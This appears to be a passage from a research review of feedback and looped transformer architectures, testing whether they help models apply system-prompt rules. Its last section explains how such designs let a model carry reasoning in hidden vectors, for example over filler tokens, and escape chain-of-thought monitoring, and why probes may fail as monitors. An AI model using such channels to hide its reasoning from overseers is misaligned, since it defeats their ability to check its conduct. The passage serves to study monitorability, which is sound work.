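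Back attention comes closest to fixing the two-step failures described earlier. On "Mozart's mother's spouse is", it learned to bring vectors from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, which fits the late-arrival explanation. But Yu and colleagues compared models trained on these tasks with the original ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra training or from the added computation of the second run. In a separate test on addition with Llama-7B, accuracy peaked at 93% with back attention in layer 6 and fell steadily as they moved it to higher layers. This supports the idea that the destination layer matters, although results for layers below 6 fluctuated widely.

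Tang and Lu made a closer comparison by fine-tuning standard models in the same way, with a similar number of trainable parameters. In their most striking result, feedback seems to have made a solution easier to learn, but the result doesn't show that the standard model had too few layers. The rows had up to 70 digits, and combining the digits in pairs would take about seven layers, while the Qwen model they used had 28.

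A small experiment by Tirosh and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that feedback adds usable depth. A model had to apply a series of rearrangements to five objects and name the final arrangement, the kind of updating that Mozer and colleagues describe. A two-layer transformer could handle only up to 6 steps, even after training eight times as long as LIFT, and did no better than chance from 12 steps on. A two-layer LIFT model that used this transformer as its teacher solved every series of up to 12 steps and half of those with 16.

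The advantage shrinks on broader tests once the added computation is counted. Cai and colleagues found that when both models had similar training budgets, the temporal residual kept its lead in competition mathematics but lost it on five other tests. Xiong and colleagues estimate that spending the extra computation on a larger ordinary model would improve results about as much, if enough new text is available.

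### Reading the prompt

During generation, feedback takes little extra computation because the previous token has already finished. But the system normally reads all of a prompt's tokens at once, so no token finishes before the next one starts. Whether feedback can help with a system-prompt rule therefore depends largely on how the model processes the prompt.

LIFT reads the prompt in one pass without feedback. Turbo Connection uses feedback on the prompt but has to read it in sequence, one group at a time. Back attention applies feedback to the prompt in its second run. The Full-bandwidth Transformer and Attention Latent Feedback can either read the prompt in one plain pass and use feedback only during generation, or add a second pass with feedback.

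In a plain pass, the question's tokens attend to the rule just as they would in an ordinary transformer. The same pass produces the first word of the answer, so feedback can't affect that word. Late-layer results from the end of the prompt can reach the lower layers only when the model processes the first word, so the second word is the earliest they can influence. That would be too late if the first word already names the competitor, though a model that reasons before answering has more time for the feedback to take effect.

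Xiong and colleagues compared reading the prompt with and without feedback on 13 short-answer tasks. The ordinary 4-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5%. Attention Latent Feedback averaged 38.0% with a plain reading of the prompt and 39.7% with a second pass that used feedback, so about three-quarters of its gain depended on the second pass. Practically all of the Full-bandwidth Transformer's gain did too. The second pass seems to matter less for longer outputs. In a test of a smaller model's prediction error on text following a 1,024-token prompt, Attention Latent Feedback kept nearly 90% of its improvement with only a plain reading.

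The second pass over a system prompt need not take much computation, because a company could run it once and reuse the resulting vectors in every conversation. But if the model has to work out that a particular question falls under the rule, the question's tokens would need a second pass too.

Wang and colleagues tested whether feedback makes earlier information available at the bottom of the network. Their test texts stated a value, added up to 256 irrelevant lines and ended in a colon. A probe on the colon's input vector can't normally recover the value, because every text ends in the same colon. When the previous token's top-layer vector was mixed in, the probe was correct at least 99.6% of the time on two such tasks. They note that the model may still not use the information.

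They also tested instruction following with IFEval, which uses requests that a program can check, such as a word limit. Their full-bandwidth model satisfied all the instructions in 34.6% of prompts after a plain reading and 34.8% after a second pass, compared with 34.9% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. Feedback made no difference, but IFEval does not test whether a model can resist a user who contradicts the system prompt. None of the feedback experiments described here used such a conflict, a retrieved correction of a remembered fact, or a safety rule, so the effect of feedback on late rules is unknown.

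### Running the same layers again

Looped models such as Ouro take a different approach, rerunning some or all of their layers on the same token before they produce a word. Xi, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline-Parallel System for Depth-Recurrent Models*, write one loop as

$$h_{k+1} = R(h_k, a),$$

where $h_k$ is the state after $k$ loops, $R$ is the repeated block of layers, and $a$ is the output of any layers before the block, which some models supply again in each loop. The weights in $R$ stay the same.

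A looped model needs no special way of reading a system prompt, because every prompt token goes through the loops. If "bank" takes on the river sense in the late layers of the first loop, the question's tokens can attend to that sense in the early layers of the second. In Mu and Wang's experiment on Ouro, queries from a later loop repaired many two-step answers in the first, which shows that a looped model can depend on late-layer results reaching early layers. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's refusals rely on its later loops, but their safety test covered trained refusals, not rules in a system prompt.

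Looping raises the depth limit without removing it. Running 32 layers four times allows 128 successive updates, and Mozer and colleagues stress that the state still moves upward with each update. Feedback between tokens lets the chain of updates grow with the text.

Each loop also adds computation for every prompt and answer token, and it adds memory because the model normally stores separate keys and values for each loop. According to the formula in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), four loops over 4,096 tokens require 16,384 stored positions per layer instead of 4,096. One design it compares, the Parallel Loop Transformer, saves memory by sharing the first loop's keys and values across loops and keeping those from later loops only for nearby tokens. Tokens in a question far from the system prompt could then attend directly only to the first loop's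 representation of a rule in that prompt, which would remove much of the benefit of looping for a rule that takes longer to interpret.

Despite these costs, Xi and colleagues trained looped models with 8 to 60 billion parameters, using two loops. They had to write a new scheduling system because standard software for splitting a model across chips sends each batch through each chip's layers in order, without returning to earlier ones.

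Another approach saves computation by varying the number of loops. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models that set the number of loops separately for each token. Such a model could run too few loops on the words of a rule if they looked easy to predict.

It is also unclear whether later loops mostly add new information. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) found that, in a pretrained model converted to use loops, further loops mainly shift probability among words that already rank high. Such a shift could help a rule that is slightly too weak. It is less like recovering an answer that depended on a missing intermediate result, although even a small shift can change which word ranks first.

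### Reasoning that leaves no text

Both families let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This matters for oversight because developers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is ignoring an instruction or planning something harmful.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing a person can interpret. In an ordinary 32-layer model, information can pass through at most 32 layers before it becomes a word. Running the layers four times raises this to 128. If the top layer's output instead feeds into the next token's input, the chain can reach 32,000 layers over a text of 1,000 tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a method for calculating upper bounds on this depth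 and argues for systems that can reason at length while keeping it low. The measure describes the depth an architecture permits, and a particular model may use far less.

Cai and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use a temporal residual. They fine-tuned a model that had one on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced 25% to 90% of the reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, the model then got 21% right on school mathematics when it answered immediately and 40% after about a thousand filler tokens. Across six tests, it gained 10 points on average, while a standard model trained the same way lost about two. Setting the carried vectors to zero at the filler tokens removed the gain. Models without this training didn't benefit from filler, so the ability doesn't appear automatically.

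Ordinary training may still move some reasoning out of the text. The temporal residual made solutions to competition problems 9% to 16% shorter, and Cai and colleagues suggest that the model has less to write because it can carry more forward. An auditor couldn't bring the reasoning back by switching the channel off, because removing the carried vectors everywhere cut accuracy on one set of problems from 70% to zero. The Full-bandwidth Transformer can still work without feedback, because its training preserves an ordinary mode. In that mode it solves about as many school problems as a standard model does.

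A saved transcript also reveals less about what such a model was computing. Running the model over the text in one ordinary pass doesn't reproduce the vectors from the original conversation. Wang and colleagues approximated them with three passes. The model's preferred next word then matched the original at 99.9% of positions, though they checked only four mathematics solutions.

Feedback might help a model apply a system-prompt rule in time, but it could also make a violation harder to explain. Kariyappa and Suh could trace violations to a particular step because the models wrote down their reasoning. Wang and colleagues propose monitoring the hidden vectors with probes instead, but a probe could detect a rule without showing whether the model used it.
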